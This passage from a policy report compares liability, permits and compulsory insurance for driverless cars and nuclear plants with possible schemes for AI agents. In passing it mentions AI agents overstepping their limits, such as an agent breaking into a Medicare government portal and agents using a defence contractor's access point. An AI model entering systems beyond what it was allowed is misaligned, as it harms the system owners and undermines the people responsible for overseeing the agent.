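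Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that in July the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia asked the appeals court to overturn it, or at least to cut the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages. That would reduce Tesla's total to about $172 million. Tesla says a pretrial agreement has the same effect, but the plaintiffs told Michigan Public (2025) that the multiple applies to the full $129 million, which would leave the award unchanged. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

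The Chamber argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented this crash. This is a fairly strong point about causation, since McGee had his foot on the accelerator and one of the plaintiffs' experts accepted that McGee could have crashed the same way without Autopilot. The Chamber's other main argument is that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature by demanding several more. This is less convincing, because Autopilot can make drivers less careful in a way that a seat belt probably doesn't. Since 2017, Cadillac had also sold a system that checked the driver's attention with a camera and worked only on mapped highways. Most carmakers hadn't copied it, but Judge Hand held a tug owner liable for not providing radios even though most tugs had none.

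A business that buys an AI agent is in much the same position as McGee. It chooses where to use the agent and might ignore the developer's instructions, while the developer can restrict the agent's use and often sees the warnings. If a wholesaler connected its invoice agent to a system that the developer's documentation rules out, and dismissed 23 alerts, the wholesaler would deserve most of the blame, but a jury might reasonably ask why the developer let the wholesaler continue.

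### Cruise and the power to suspend a permit

A driverless taxi has no driver like Vasquez or McGee whom the company could blame for not paying attention. The company that develops the driving system usually also runs the cars, decides where they go and arranges the liability insurance. But American victims generally still have to prove that the company was careless or the car defective. Britain, by contrast, has passed a statute that makes a named company legally responsible for how the car drives. William Widen, a law professor, and Philip Koopman, an engineer, have proposed a simpler test for America, under which the company would be liable whenever its car did something that would be negligent if a human driver did it.

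Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian there and threw her into the path of a Cruise taxi, which also hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

Cruise met regulators the next day and played a video of the crash, but its staff didn't mention the dragging. Cruise later said it had shown the whole video. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) said it had seen only the part up to the first stop and had learned about the rest from another agency.

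The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, 22 days after the crash. techyes (2023) quotes a Cruise spokesperson saying the company would pause its driverless service as a result. Within two months Cruise had stopped driverless operations nationwide and its chief executive had resigned. General Motors gave up on the taxis in December 2024.

Cruise later agreed to pay comparatively small fines for the incomplete disclosure: $112,500 to California's utilities commission, $1.5 million to the federal road safety regulator, and $500,000 to settle a criminal case over a false report.

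The permit gave Cruise a strong reason to be honest, because the DMV could close the business as soon as it stopped trusting the company, but Cruise failed to act on that reason. OpenAI had no such permit to lose when it waited 29 days to tell Services Australia about the Medicare breach. The DMV could also penalize only the company at fault, and Waymo, Cruise's main competitor in San Francisco, kept its permit.

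### Waymo's safety record

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, says its cars had 841 fewer injury crashes over 271 million driverless miles than human drivers would have had, a reduction of 82% (Slashdot, *Waymo Says Its Self-Driving Cars Reduced Injury-Causing Accidents by 82%*, 2026). That works out to about 185 crashes instead of about 1,025. Waymo puts the reduction in serious crashes at 95% (Carscoops, *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes*, 2026).

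Waymo compares the number of crashes its cars are in, whoever caused them, with an estimate of how many human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same cities. The estimate is based on police records and mileage data. It needs adjusting because people don't report every minor injury to the police, and because taxis spend more time than most cars on busy streets. Errors in these adjustments could change the result, but probably not by enough to remove such a large gap.

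The comparison has other limits. The human average includes drunk drivers and people in old cars without automatic brakes, so a sober driver in a new car would be harder to beat. The record is also still too short to compare deaths reliably. American roads have roughly 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, so human drivers would normally have about three in 271 million miles.

Independent research supports the general conclusion. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group funded by insurers, studied about 50 million of Waymo's miles. The institute found 1.28 crashes per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) reports that Waymo's result was less favourable in Austin. Hughes cautions in *IIHS Claims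 Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers If You Squint* (2026) that crash data on driverless cars are much harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

A fleet with a good average safety record can still have a dangerous fault. The Miami Herald reports that in early May 2026 Waymo recalled about 3,800 taxis because a software defect had caused some of them to drive into flooded roads. Later that month Waymo took its cars off freeways in four areas to improve how they handled construction zones, according to SFist (2026). By the end of November it had issued two more recalls, one before it had a fix. Because Waymo runs the whole fleet, it can correct a software fault by updating every car, whereas an ordinary carmaker has to persuade thousands of owners to accept a repair.

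### The freeway ban and tickets without a driver

Waymo's software improvements didn't solve the problem with construction zones. The Associated Press reports in *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) that three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 on 5 November. Potter, in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, also describes a widely shared video of a Waymo trying to get past police who were holding back traffic.

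On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then also stopped using freeways in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where the order didn't apply. Three months earlier, the California Public Utilities Commission's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) had approved the company's passenger safety plan for a larger area and a new type of car. Regulators can therefore use permits to reward a company for performing well as well as to punish it for performing badly.

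Waymo said that nobody was hurt in these incidents. If so, nobody had an injury to sue over, however dangerous the driving was. A regulator has a large advantage over a court because it can act on a near miss. The ban could still do some harm, because passengers who would have taken a Waymo on the freeway may now ride with a more dangerous human driver. But the DMV was dealing with a fault that had already recurred and could kill a road worker, and it let the cars keep running on city streets.

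California has also changed how police deal with smaller violations. Traffic tickets normally go to the driver, so when officers in San Bruno stopped a Waymo for an illegal U-turn in September 2025, they had nobody to give one to. According to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*, rules the DMV approved in April 2026 under the state's Assembly Bill 1777 let police cite the company instead. The officer issues a notice of noncompliance, which the company has to report to the DMV. Unlike an ordinary ticket, the notice doesn't carry a set fine, but the DMV can consider it when reviewing the company's permit.

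This suits a fleet better than a fine would. A $200 fine is trivial for Waymo, but the same software drives all its cars, so if one makes an illegal turn, thousands of others may do the same. The rules also require companies to answer calls from emergency services within 30 seconds. Emergency officials can tell a company to keep its fleet out of an area, and the cars have two minutes to leave.

### How much did liability do?

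Waymo's safety record can't show which of these pressures made its cars safer, because the company faces lawsuits, permits, recalls and public opinion all at once. Comparing states doesn't help much either, because Texans get some of the benefit of California's rules. Waymo runs similar software everywhere, and it took its cars off Austin's freeways after an order from California. So although Texas had no comparable permits for most of the period, the weaker result in Austin is not strong evidence that permits work.

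The speed of each response is more informative.

| Incident | Response | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| Uber crash, March 2018 | Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests | 8 days |
| Tesla crash, April 2019 | A jury found Tesla partly liable | More than 6 years |
| Cruise crash, October 2023 | California suspended Cruise's driverless permits | 22 days |
| Waymo cars in a closed construction zone, November 2026 | California barred Waymo from freeways | 6 days |

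Tesla strengthened Autopilot's checks on drivers before the Benavides verdict, through a recall of about two million cars in December 2023 that followed a federal investigation. Lawsuits already under way may have added to the pressure for that change. Since the verdict, Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot lawsuits, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*. So far the verdict has affected Tesla's willingness to pay victims more clearly than it has affected the design of its cars.

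Losing a permit can cost a company more than a lawsuit. If a company has 3,000 taxis that each earn $200 a day, a 30-day suspension costs it $18 million in revenue. Cruise reportedly paid between $8 million and $12 million to the woman its taxi dragged.

Permits and recalls probably did the most to correct particular faults after they were discovered. Reputation must have helped too, since Waymo's freeway pause in May was voluntary and few people will get into a driverless car they don't trust. Liability may do more to prevent the ordinary collisions that no regulator investigates, because a company that pays for each collision saves money by having fewer. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it. Liability is also the only one of these pressures that compensates victims.

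### Cars and software agents

The comparison with AI agents works best when one company controls every copy. In the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic were in a similar position to Waymo, because they ran their own models and could stop or change them. A developer that supplies a model through the cloud can also correct a fault for all its customers at once, but nobody can do this for an open-weight model that thousands of people have downloaded.

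Self-driving cars have a much narrower task than general-purpose AI agents. Waymo's taxis carry passengers along roads in areas that regulators have approved, whereas a single general-purpose agent might both pay invoices and research medical spending. A regulator couldn't inspect every setting where such an agent might work, but it could require a permit for especially risky activities, such as testing a model's hacking ability on a system with any route to the internet.

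The harm from a car is also much easier to see. Anyone driving past could have spotted three taxis in a construction zone, and federal rules require companies to report crashes involving automated cars. Nobody noticed the Medicare breach until OpenAI searched its records. The power to suspend a permit is of little use to a regulator that doesn't know about the incidents.

Agents also lack a good human benchmark. Researchers can estimate how often human drivers crash from police records and mileage data, but nobody collects similar figures on how often clerks pay forged invoices. For some of what agents do, the human rate would be close to zero. Office workers who can't find a statistic almost never break into a government server to get it, so a developer whose agents did so once in every million tasks couldn't defend that record by comparing it with the human rate, as Waymo does with its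 crash record.

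## The British law on automated vehicles: a named company and an insurer that pays first

Two British statutes should spare most people hit by a driverless car from having to prove carelessness or a defect, which American victims usually must do. The *Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018* makes the car's insurer pay the victim and lets the insurer recover the money afterwards. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* makes a named company responsible for how the car drives. Much of the 2024 Act does not apply yet, so the scheme is largely untested.

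### The insurer pays first

British drivers already have to insure against injuring other people, but the insurer normally pays only if its driver was at fault. When a car drives itself, there may be no driver at fault. Under the 2018 Act, the insurer is liable if the car caused the accident while driving itself, and the victim doesn't have to show that anyone was careless or that the car had a defect. The person in the driving seat can claim too. The insurer owes compensation for death, injury and, up to a limit, damage to property, but not for damage to the car itself or for purely financial loss.

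The Act doesn't define "caused". Suppose a child runs out so close to a self-driving car that no driver could have stopped. A court could hold the insurer liable because the Act doesn't mention fault. It could also decide that the child caused the accident, and then victims would still have to argue about how well the car drove. The Act helps victims a little because the car need only have partly caused the accident.

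A court can reduce the payment if the victim was partly to blame, for example by cycling at night without lights. To let the court weigh the blame on both sides, the Act treats the car's behaviour as if it were the insurer's fault. The person in charge of the car gets nothing if the accident happened entirely because they carelessly let it drive itself at the wrong time.

Owners also have to look after the software. A policy can exclude an insured person's own injuries if they made software changes that the policy prohibits, or didn't install an update that they knew, or should have known, was safety-critical. The insurer still pays an injured third party, but can then reclaim the money from the person responsible as far as the policy allows. *Call for Evidence*, the law firm DAC Beachcroft's response to a government consultation, says that regulations still need to specify which updates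 are safety-critical, who must install them and how quickly.

Once the insurer has settled with the victim, it can claim from anyone else who would have been liable to the victim, such as another driver or the carmaker. But it has only the claim the victim had, so it must prove negligence or a defect. That lawsuit is still difficult, but the insurer has to bring it instead of the victim.

### A careful and competent driver

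The 2024 Act lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle that can travel "autonomously", safely and legally. A vehicle travels autonomously if its equipment controls it and nobody is watching in order to step in immediately. Each authorisation specifies where and in what conditions the vehicle may drive itself, so a car might be authorised only for motorways in dry weather.

The Act requires the government to aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers". Its consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026), proposes to set the standard at this minimum. When an earlier government suggested the same standard, 56% of respondents supported it and 39% opposed it. Some critics wanted a more ambitious standard because software doesn't get tired or drunk. Developers replied that nobody has defined or measured a higher standard. The government worries that a stricter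 British rule would delay cars that could save lives.

The proposed standard is stricter than it sounds, because average driving includes driving while distracted or drunk. The draft also assesses how a car behaves, including how it anticipates hazards and treats other road users, instead of relying on crash statistics. That seems wise, because good overall figures like Waymo's can hide a specific fault.

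### Who answers for the driving

Every authorised vehicle must have an authorised self-driving entity, a company with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to drive safely and legally. The company must be of good repute and good financial standing, and a public register will show which company is responsible for which vehicle. The regulator deals with that one company even if several firms made the sensors, software and brakes.

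If nobody in the car is in a position to take control, a licensed operator must also oversee the journey and respond to problems. One company can fill both roles. Anyone who runs a driverless car without a licensed operator commits a crime, and the maximum sentence is life imprisonment if the car kills someone.

Some cars will drive themselves with a person in the driving seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge. This person is immune from prosecution for how the car drives itself, but must still be licensed and sober. The immunity doesn't cover someone who deliberately interferes with the equipment so that the car drives itself where it shouldn't.

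The immunity can also end during a journey. The car may ask the user to take over within a set period, and the user then becomes responsible as a driver. The Act requires the period to be long enough for the user to prepare, and the car must cope safely if the user doesn't respond. DAC Beachcroft opposes a general minimum of ten seconds, citing a study in which people's steering remained erratic for up to 40 seconds after they took over. At 70 mph, a car travels more than 300 metres in ten seconds. If the period is too short, the law would blame a person who had very little control, recreating Elish's moral crumple zone.

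### Sanctions and investigations

The strongest penalties are for hiding information. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading information relevant to safety, or fails to provide safety information that the law requires. The employee it nominated as responsible for that information can also be guilty, and so can a senior manager who agreed to the offence. The maximum sentence is five years in prison, or 14 years if the missing information would have revealed a heightened risk of a particular kind of dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone.

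A company or nominated employee has a defence if they prove they took all reasonable precautions. This defence makes the offences easier to justify than the American proposal to imprison executives over hacking they should have foreseen. The offences also go further than the fines Cruise paid for its incomplete account of the San Francisco crash.

After a single traffic offence by a car, the government can fine the company, order it to prevent similar offences, or suspend the authorisation. It can also issue a redress notice, which requires the company to make up for loss, damage, or "inconvenience or annoyance" to road users. CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* describes these notices as working alongside the insurer's liability. They could cover losses that the insurer doesn't, but a victim can't demand one.

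Separate inspectors will investigate what caused accidents, without deciding who was to blame. They can require people to provide evidence, and their reports may contain facts that point to someone's fault. Regulations will determine whether courts can use these reports. If courts can use them, insurers could recover money more easily, but engineers might be less open with the inspectors.

### What is in force

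The insurer's duty to pay first has applied since April 2021. Simmons & Simmons' *Key Updates to the UK’s Self-Driving Regime* (2026) reports that permits for driverless passenger services became available on 15 May 2026, and that applications for a pilot scheme opened a week later. From 7 January 2027, companies may not describe a car as "self-driving" or "driverless" in their marketing unless the government has approved it as such.

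The government can't authorise any vehicle under the 2024 Act until Parliament approves the safety standard. In *New consultation on draft statutory statement of safety principles for automated vehicles* (Lightwood, 2026), a minister told Parliament that it would receive the final version in 2027. Carrilho gives 2027 as the target for the whole scheme, which looks optimistic because many regulations are still missing.

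The London Assembly Transport Committee's *Who's driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026) reported in October that no fully driverless passenger service had launched in Europe, though several companies hoped to start in London by the end of the year. Transport for London must consent first, but under the Act, failing to reply within six weeks counts as consent. The rule that the insurer pays first might not help anyone injured by a pilot taxi, because it covers only vehicles that the government has listed under the 2018 Act or, later, authorised under the 2024 Act.

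### One crash under the full scheme

Suppose a commuter in 2029 is reading email while her authorised car drives itself along a dual carriageway. The car changes lanes and hits a speeding motorcyclist, who breaks his leg. A court would value his injuries and ruined motorcycle at £100,000, but would reduce the damages by 20% because he was speeding, leaving £80,000.

The commuter's insurer is the only company likely to pay the motorcyclist anything in the first month. The Act sets no deadline, but the insurer can cover his lost wages and treatment while the two sides work out the total. If the commuter turns out to have been steering, the same policy covers her driving, so he doesn't have to choose between two insurers.

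The commuter also hurt her wrist. She can claim for the injury if the car was driving itself, but motor insurance generally won't compensate her for a crash she caused, so the insurer needs the car's records to establish who was driving. According to the Department for Transport's *Developing the Automated Vehicles Regulatory Framework* (2025), the 2024 Act doesn't itself oblige companies to share this data with insurers. The department is considering such a duty, and might require companies to keep the data for 39 months, which is the usual three years for bringing an injury claim plus three months to retrieve the records.

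Who pays in the end depends on why the car changed lanes. If the software was defective when the car was sold, the insurer can recover from the carmaker under the Consumer Protection Act 1987 without proving carelessness. The Act generally covers only defects present when the product was supplied, so if a later update introduced the fault, the insurer would probably have to prove negligence. If the commuter had ignored a safety-critical update, the insurer could recover from her instead. If nobody else is liable, the insurer bears the loss and recovers it gradually through premiums.

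The commuter has committed no driving offence by letting the car drive. The authorised self-driving entity could face a fine or an order to correct the software, and the government could stop every car of that type from changing lanes by itself. If the company had concealed earlier near misses that the law required it to report, its managers might also face prison.

### Does the cost reach the developer?

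An insurer with a single £80,000 claim might have to spend more than that on software experts, so it may not try to recover the money. But an insurer with 50 similar claims can spread the cost of one investigation across all of them and will notice the pattern, neither of which an injured motorcyclist can do. Clyde & Co's *Automated vehicles* (2025) identifies access to the vehicle's data as a key question for these recovery claims, because an insurer that can't see what the software did will struggle to prove that the software was at fault.

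If insurers can recover from the developer only part of what they pay out, the developer may have too little reason to fix a fault. Suppose a fault causes 300 crashes a year that cost insurers £40,000 each, or £12 million in total, and the developer could fix it for £5 million. The repair pays for itself within a year only if insurers would otherwise recover more than about 42% of their payouts. Below that, much of the cost stays with people who insure cars. They may eventually avoid a model with high premiums, but the developer could take a long time to fix the fault in response.

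The insurer's ability to recover its payout from the developer matters less when the developer also runs the fleet and buys the insurance. An insurer generally can't sue its own customer for a covered loss, but it can raise that customer's premiums after a year of high claims.

The threat of a suspended authorisation probably gives the company a stronger incentive than the insurer's claim does, because a suspension could affect every car it has sold. But a regulator might hesitate to take the feature away from 100,000 private owners, and could restrict it on certain roads instead.

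### Germany's keeper and remote supervisor

Germany has kept its ordinary rule for car accidents. The keeper, usually the owner, is strictly liable for injury and property damage arising from the car's operation, whether a person or software was driving. The few exceptions include force majeure. Victims can claim directly from the keeper's insurer. The keeper's liability for deaths and injuries is limited to €10 million per accident when the car drives itself, twice the usual limit.

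A German victim therefore rarely needs to know whether the software was on. The keeper would also normally be liable to the child who ran out, a case the British statute leaves unclear. But the keeper's insurer would find it just as hard as a British insurer to recover money from the developer.

Since 2021 German law has allowed driverless cars in approved areas if a human "technical supervisor" is available remotely. The supervisor doesn't watch the road continuously, but can approve or reject manoeuvres the car proposes, such as crossing a solid white line to pass a parked lorry, and can switch off the driving system. Keeping a human approver for the rare decisions the car can't make alone is much more realistic than what Uber asked of its safety driver.

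### Could the scheme work for AI agents?

A legislature that wanted to copy the British scheme for AI agents could find an equivalent for each of its main parts.

| Automated vehicles | AI agents |
|---|---|
| Authorisation for particular roads and conditions | Approval for particular tasks, such as paying existing suppliers |
| Authorised self-driving entity | The agent builder or the model developer |
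| Licensed operator | The deployer |
| Motor insurer | An insurer that pays third parties harmed by the agent |

This scheme would work fairly well for the wholesaler's invoice agent. The agent's builder would be responsible for its behaviour, the wholesaler would watch for problems, and an insurer would compensate a stranger whose website the agent crashed. The test of good financial standing would also exclude developers who couldn't pay for the harm they might cause.

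The most obvious thing AI agents lack is an equivalent of a number plate. A person hit by a car can usually trace its keeper and insurer, and Britain has a fund for victims of uninsured drivers. The householder whose agents used a defence contractor's access point couldn't even identify the agent responsible. *Law at the Speed of AI* proposes registering agents and their owners, but an agent can copy itself, and people can run open-weight models without telling anyone.

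General-purpose agents also lack a bounded task like driving. The regulator would have to approve the agent's tools and permissions as well as its purpose, and test what it does when it gets stuck.

There is also no agreed standard of competence for AI agents. Driving examiners have long judged whether people drive safely, and British officials have adapted the examiners' methods for automated vehicles. A regulator could probably write a similar test for an AI bookkeeper, but "careful and competent" is too vague a standard for testing a general assistant.

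Some British rules would need changes before they could help victims like those in 2026. The insurer doesn't have to cover purely financial loss, so Hugging Face would recover little. The 2024 Act counts a car's behaviour as a traffic offence if the same behaviour by a human driver would be an offence without any proof of the driver's state of mind. This test covers running a red light, but hacking offences generally require intent or knowledge, so it wouldn't cover an agent's break-in. A national scheme would also be hard to apply to agents abroad. Australia can keep an unauthorised car off its roads, but it couldn't have inspected the OpenAI agent that entered the Medicare portal from another country.

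Germany's keeper rule would be easier to copy because it needs no test of competence. A deployer would be strictly liable for its agents and would have to insure them and keep a person available to approve unusual acts. This would give the wholesaler a reason to limit its agent's permissions, but it would leave insurers to pursue the developer over faults in the model.

A narrow version of the British scheme could start with agents that make payments, since banks already identify account holders and can refuse to connect an unapproved agent. The offences for hiding safety information could apply much more widely, because they don't depend on a number plate or a task with set limits. The legislature would first have to require developers to report when their agents enter someone else's system. OpenAI had no clear duty to do this in the Medicare case.

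## Compulsory insurance: the nuclear model and the market for AI agent cover

The British motor scheme can pay victims first because drivers already have to carry insurance. American law also requires nuclear plant operators to carry insurance, and some researchers want to extend that requirement to companies that develop the most capable AI models. Businesses can already buy insurance for AI agents, but nobody has to, and the largest policies on sale cover about $50 million.

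### What compulsory insurance adds to liability

A victim with a good claim against a bankrupt start-up usually gets nothing. If the start-up had to carry liability insurance, the victim could collect from its insurer. Compulsory insurance also makes a developer pay premiums before anything goes wrong, for a risk it might otherwise ignore because a lawsuit could be years away.

Insurance can also make a judgment-proof firm more careful. Without insurance, the firm with $20 million in assets wouldn't spend $2 million to cut its risk of a $100 million accident from 5% to 1%. If it is strictly liable and has to insure for the full $100 million, a fair premium is $5 million without the precaution and $1 million with it. The firm now takes the precaution because it saves $4 million in premiums and costs only $2 million.

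This works only if the insurer can tell whether the firm took the precaution. If it can't, it has to charge the same premium either way. The precaution then saves the firm nothing, and insurance removes even the weak incentive the firm had before.

Insurance doesn't make anyone liable, because a liability insurer owes only what its customer owes. If American negligence law gives Hugging Face no claim for its financial losses, forcing OpenAI to insure wouldn't create one. Ben Hayum of the Center for a New American Security, quoted by Eastland, says it is unsettled whether AI companies must secure their models against contributing to harm. A legislature could settle that question first, or make the insurer pay regardless of who was at fault, as Britain does for cars. It could also set up a no-fault scheme of the kind Haykel describes, which compensates victims without assigning blame.

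### How the Price–Anderson Act works

According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), electric utilities refused to invest in nuclear plants until insurance limited their possible losses. Congress responded in 1957 with the Price–Anderson Act, which it has extended several times, most recently to 2065.

The operator of each large reactor site must buy $500 million of private liability insurance. If an accident costs more than that, every reactor operator in the country has to contribute, however safe its own plant is. Each can owe up to about $158 million per reactor for one accident, at no more than about $25 million a year. With around 95 reactors in the scheme, this shared layer comes to about $15 billion. (Trout and colleagues put it at about $13 billion, which is close to the figure before the last inflation adjustment.)

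The companies owe victims nothing beyond roughly $15.5 billion. If an accident at a commercial plant causes more damage than that, the Act commits Congress to review the accident and take whatever action it decides is necessary. Trout and colleagues describe the government as the next layer, but the Act doesn't guarantee these victims any particular sum.

The scheme also channels liability, directing every claim towards one party. In many countries only the plant's operator can be liable, so the companies that designed the reactor or made its valves are immune. American law channels the claims through insurance instead. Victims can sue the valve maker, but the operator's policy has to cover anyone liable for the accident. After a serious release of radiation, the operator has to give up some defences, including the defence that it took reasonable care.

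Channelling liability to the operator means that victims don't have to find out which company caused the accident, and suppliers don't each have to buy cover for the same risk. But a supplier then has less to lose from selling a bad valve, so the operator has to insist on good ones.

The 1979 Three Mile Island accident is the scheme's largest test so far, but neither it nor any other accident has required money from the shared layer. Insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, including living expenses for families who had left their homes.

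Europe requires roughly a tenth as much cover as the United States. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) gives the minimum layers under the Paris Convention as €700 million from private insurance, €500 million from the national government and €300 million from member states together.

### Is the cap a subsidy?

A nuclear accident could cost far more than $15.5 billion. In 2016 the Japanese government put the cost of the Fukushima disaster at nearly $200 billion, including the clean-up. An American operator doesn't have to insure against losses on that scale, so critics call the cap a subsidy.

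Estimates of its value vary widely. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell calculated in 1990 that it was worth about $22 million a year per reactor. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected their method in 1998 and got about $2.3 million. In 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000. The main difficulty is estimating the chance of an accident much larger than any the United States has had.

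Trout (2024), in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, defends caps by pointing out that a company can't pay more than it has. If the law sets the cap well above a company's assets and requires the company to insure up to the cap, victims should receive more than they would from a bankrupt company with unlimited liability. This is a good argument, and the shared layer strengthens it, since few utilities could pay $15 billion alone.

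Trout and colleagues also point out that the scheme has earned the government a modest net revenue, but this is weak evidence about whether there is a subsidy. Suppose the government provides free cover for a $100 billion loss that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year. That cover is worth $100 million a year, yet there is a 94% chance that the government will pay nothing over 60 years.

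The cap is therefore a subsidy, though possibly a small one. It probably mainly affects how many reactors operators build, because an operator that doesn't pay for the largest accidents may build plants that aren't worth their full cost.

### Copying the scheme for frontier AI

Trout would apply most of the nuclear scheme to developers of frontier models. A developer would be strictly liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause, or easily could have caused, catastrophic losses. Nobody else in the supply chain would be liable, and the developer would have to insure up to a cap. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful and thinks it would mainly make them reduce their activity. But reducing activity may be the right response to a risk that developers can't remove by being careful.

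Trout argues that the companies that most underestimate the danger are likely to move fastest and lead the industry, so the market rewards the developers with the worst judgement about risk. An insurer doesn't share the founders' optimism, so it charges them a premium based on its own estimate of the danger.

A later article, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025), recommends a narrower requirement. Developers would have to insure only against catastrophes, ideally through one specialist insurer or a mutual (an insurer owned by its policyholders). The law would ban pure captives, insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself, because they leave the risk with that company.

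Some possible catastrophes are too large for any insurer to cover. For these, *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes that the government charge developers a fee based on their risk and spend it on safety research. Trout prefers this to Gabriel Weil's proposal for punitive damages after near misses because it should involve less litigation. But officials setting the fee would have to estimate the chance of catastrophe, as juries would under Weil's proposal.

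The nuclear comparison is imperfect. Inspectors can measure a radiation leak, and it can come from only a few known sites, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an insurable AI incident. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) consider civilian nuclear power the closest parallel to frontier AI, but accept that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe can seem less clear.

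Exclusive liability also makes more sense for AI companies that control how their agents are used. A nuclear operator controls its plant, so it is reasonable to direct every claim to the operator. OpenAI had the same kind of control over the agents in the 2026 incidents. But if only the developer could be liable, a hospital using another company's agent would have little reason to limit the agent's access.

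The shared layer may be the most useful part to copy. If five developers had to cover $15 billion of damage together, each would owe up to $3 billion for a competitor's accident and would want to know how that competitor tests its models. A developer outside the scheme, perhaps because it operates abroad, would benefit without paying.

### What businesses can buy in 2026

Most businesses have general liability insurance, which covers injuries and property damage they cause to others. Older policies don't mention AI, so they may cover an agent's mistakes by default. Trout and colleagues call this "silent coverage" and say it made up more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents in March 2026. Insurers charged nothing extra for that exposure and mostly don't know how large it is.

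Insurers have started to remove cover for AI from general liability policies. Since January 2026, standard forms from the Insurance Services Office, which drafts policy wording for American insurers, have let them exclude generative AI. The forms define this as a machine-learning system that can create content, including text and code, so the exclusions would probably apply to most AI agents. W. R. Berkley, Cincinnati Financial and Philadelphia Insurance have filed their own exclusions. State regulators have approved more than 80% of such forms, according to Trout and colleagues. A florist who renews a policy without reading the new wording could lose cover that the old policy might have provided for an AI agent.

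A small specialist market is also growing. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) catalogues it from the insurers' public materials. The table shows some of the main products.

| Insurer | What it advertises |
|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | Up to $50 million for harm by AI agents, including false output and data leaks |
| Armilla | Up to $25 million for model errors and agent failures |
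| Munich Re | Backing for a supplier's promise that its model will perform to a set standard |
| Apollo | Liability cover for autonomous systems |
| Coalition | Cyber insurance that includes AI, and help in responding to deepfakes |

The largest of these limits is a tenth of the insurance one nuclear site must carry. Trout and colleagues think limits in the billions are achievable by 2030 if insurers cooperate.

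Leung and colleagues compared 26 insurance products and exclusions with 55 threats, from data leaks to rogue agents. In the 461 cases where an insurer's position was visible, insurers offered cover in about 53%, excluded the threat in 20% and were unclear in the rest. These figures probably overstate the cover, because the comparison relied on marketing and public filings instead of signed contracts.

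The cover insurers advertise is also a poor match for what goes wrong. A companion study of 3,054 reported incidents found none involving model drift, a gradual decline in a model's accuracy, yet seven products cover it. Only three cover deepfake fraud, the most common recent problem.

Insurers increasingly want to test an agent before covering it. AIUC ties its cover to its own standard, AIUC-1, which requires independent performance tests every quarter. The alternatives are less specific. ISO 42001, an international standard, mostly concerns how a company manages AI and sets no pass mark for reliability. The US government's AI Risk Management Framework recommends tests but offers no certification. STAR for AI offers certification but concentrates on cybersecurity.

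This comparison comes from Trout and colleagues. Trout and two co-authors work for AIUC, which they disclose, and they acknowledge that AIUC's standard is more burdensome than the others and changes every quarter. Repeated testing still makes sense for products that change as often as AI agents do.

### Pricing a single task

An insurer normally sets a premium by multiplying the expected number of claims by their expected average cost, then adding a margin for expenses and bad years. This is difficult to do for AI agents because they have almost no claims history. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing that history with the agent's trace, the log of every action it took on a task.

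The method scores each action for how much it affects, how uncertain the agent was, when it happened, and how clearly the log links it to any harm. It then multiplies the result by a score for how hard the action is to undo. Reading a file can't damage anything, so it scores zero. The trace's overall score combines the average action score with the scores of the riskiest actions, and a formula converts it into the probability of a claim.

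In the worked example, an agent fixes the way a program reads dates and then runs a bulk update on a company's live database. Only two of its ten actions change anything. The update accounts for almost all the risk, because it overwrites live records without a trial run. The method gives an estimated 22.1% chance of a claim and a typical loss of $29,200.

Expected loss = 0.221 × $29,200 = $6,453

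Premium = (1.05 × $6,453) + (0.3 × $18,327) + $50 = $12,324

The first part of the premium is the expected loss plus 5%. The $18,327 is the estimated average loss in the worst 5% of cases, and the insurer charges 30% of it to help pay for bad years. The last $50 covers administration.

The estimate for the worst cases looks too low. If a claim costs $29,200 and has a 22.1% chance of happening, then the worst 5% of cases all cost $29,200. Using that figure would raise the premium to about $15,600.

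Either price is far too high for a routine database job, but the software company can compare it with the cost of a human review, which the study assumes is about $80. The method can also flag the update before it runs, so the company could have a human approve that one action and let the agent carry out the other nine without approval.

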